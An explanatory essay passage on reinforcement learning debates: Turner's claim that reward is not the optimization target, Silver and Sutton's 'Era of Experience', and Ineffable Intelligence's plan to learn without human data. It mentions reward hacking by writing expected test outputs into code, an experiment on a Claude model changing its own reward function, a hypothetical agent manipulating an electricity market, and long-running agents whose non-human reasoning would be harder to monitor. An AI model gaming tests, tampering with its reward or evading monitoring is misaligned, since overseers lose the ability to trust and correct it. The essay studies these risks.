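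Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything correlated with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in a room, training for reward is also training for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't aim at that above everything else. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin, is good evidence that a trained system can pursue something correlated with reward instead of the reward itself.

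Some mathematical results guarantee that a learner will end up maximising its reward. Turner points out that these results assume the learner explores every option thoroughly, including those that would destroy it, and no real agent does this.

One commenter on the essay agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but notes that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. Other critics think Turner's argument applies to too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern's argument that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. MuZero, for example, predicts future rewards in Atari and searches for actions that lead to them. Turner later added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the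 environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

Language models raise another difficulty, because they have read about reward before their training by reward begins. A model could already have thoughts about earning reward, which training might then strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that this case still needed analysis, and has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely. *Two notions of a goal* adds that an agent with a training cut-off still chooses actions after its release but no longer learns from feedback, whereas people and other continual learners do both at the same time.

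Reward hacking doesn't show whether a model seeks reward itself. A model that writes the expected outputs into its program may be after the reward or may only be trying to pass the tests, and either motive would produce the same program. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials. This result supports Turner's view, although the experiment tested only one way of seeking reward.

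Turner's argument is compatible with the reward-is-enough hypothesis because the hypothesis is about the abilities an agent acquires, not its goals. But if Turner is right, writing down the correct reward does not guarantee a system whose goals match its designers' goals.

### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton turned the trial-and-error conjecture into a programme for AI research in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into three eras. AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, and GPT-3, an early large language model, began the era of human data. The era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, which learned by interacting with a proof checker.

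*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) quotes the four changes that Silver and Sutton expect. Agents will learn from a continuous stream of experience instead of short conversations. They will act and observe in the world as well as through text. Their rewards will come from the effects of their actions, not from a person judging those actions in advance. They will plan in ways that need not resemble human reasoning.

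Rewarding measured results instead of human approval would remove one known weakness. A person who approves an exercise plan by reading it may be wrong about whether it works, so a language model can learn to write plans that merely sound good. Measuring the user's fitness three months later is a better test, but it is slow, and a single measurement gives little information about which parts of the plan helped.

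The safety objections that Vamplew and colleagues raised against the 2021 paper also apply here. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up all resources. The machine's reward would be an accurate measurement of the world, so basing rewards on real effects does not remove this danger. They also warn that software that trades electricity for a household may learn to manipulate the market if its only reward is lower bills and greater comfort.

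An agent that acts for months gives people fewer natural points to check its work than one that answers a single question. If it also reasons in non-human terms, its written reasoning will be harder to monitor, and reading that reasoning is one of the main ways researchers now detect cheating. Vamplew and colleagues recommend separate rewards for separate aims, regular human review, and an agent that defers to people when it is unsure how to trade one aim against another. They accept that these measures might not be enough to control a machine much more intelligent than its supervisors.

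### Ineffable Intelligence and the case for human data

Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* reported in January 2026 that Silver was leaving to start Ineffable Intelligence. The London company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion within a few months of its founding, according to *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B to build an AI*. It aims to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, which has invested in the company, summarise the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope the system will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

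This claim goes further than the evidence from AlphaProof, the system said to have opened the era of experience. AlphaProof was first trained on human text and proofs, so its results are evidence that a system can learn from experience after learning from human data, but not that it can do without human data.

Most of the strongest results outside board games have also combined human data with training by reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text, and AlphaStar's training by reward worked far better when human games guided it. DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge because it almost never reached a reward. Human data solves this problem by giving the system enough skill to succeed occasionally, so that it has some rewards to learn from.

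Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that human data also limits what a system can learn. In their example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. The best evidence for this view is that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, surpassed AlphaGo Master, which had started from them. But nobody has a simulator for language or science as reliable as the rules of Go. AlphaGo also started from human games and still found move 37, so starting from human data does not confine a system to what people already know.

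Pretraining may even fit the 2021 reward-is-enough hypothesis. If designers can give a machine the kind of knowledge that evolution gives a gazelle, they could do so by first training it on human text. Ineffable's plan rules this out. A superlearner that developed language or mathematics without human examples would be strong evidence that trial and error can replace human data. It would still have to reach a useful level at a reasonable cost to show that trial and error is the more practical method.
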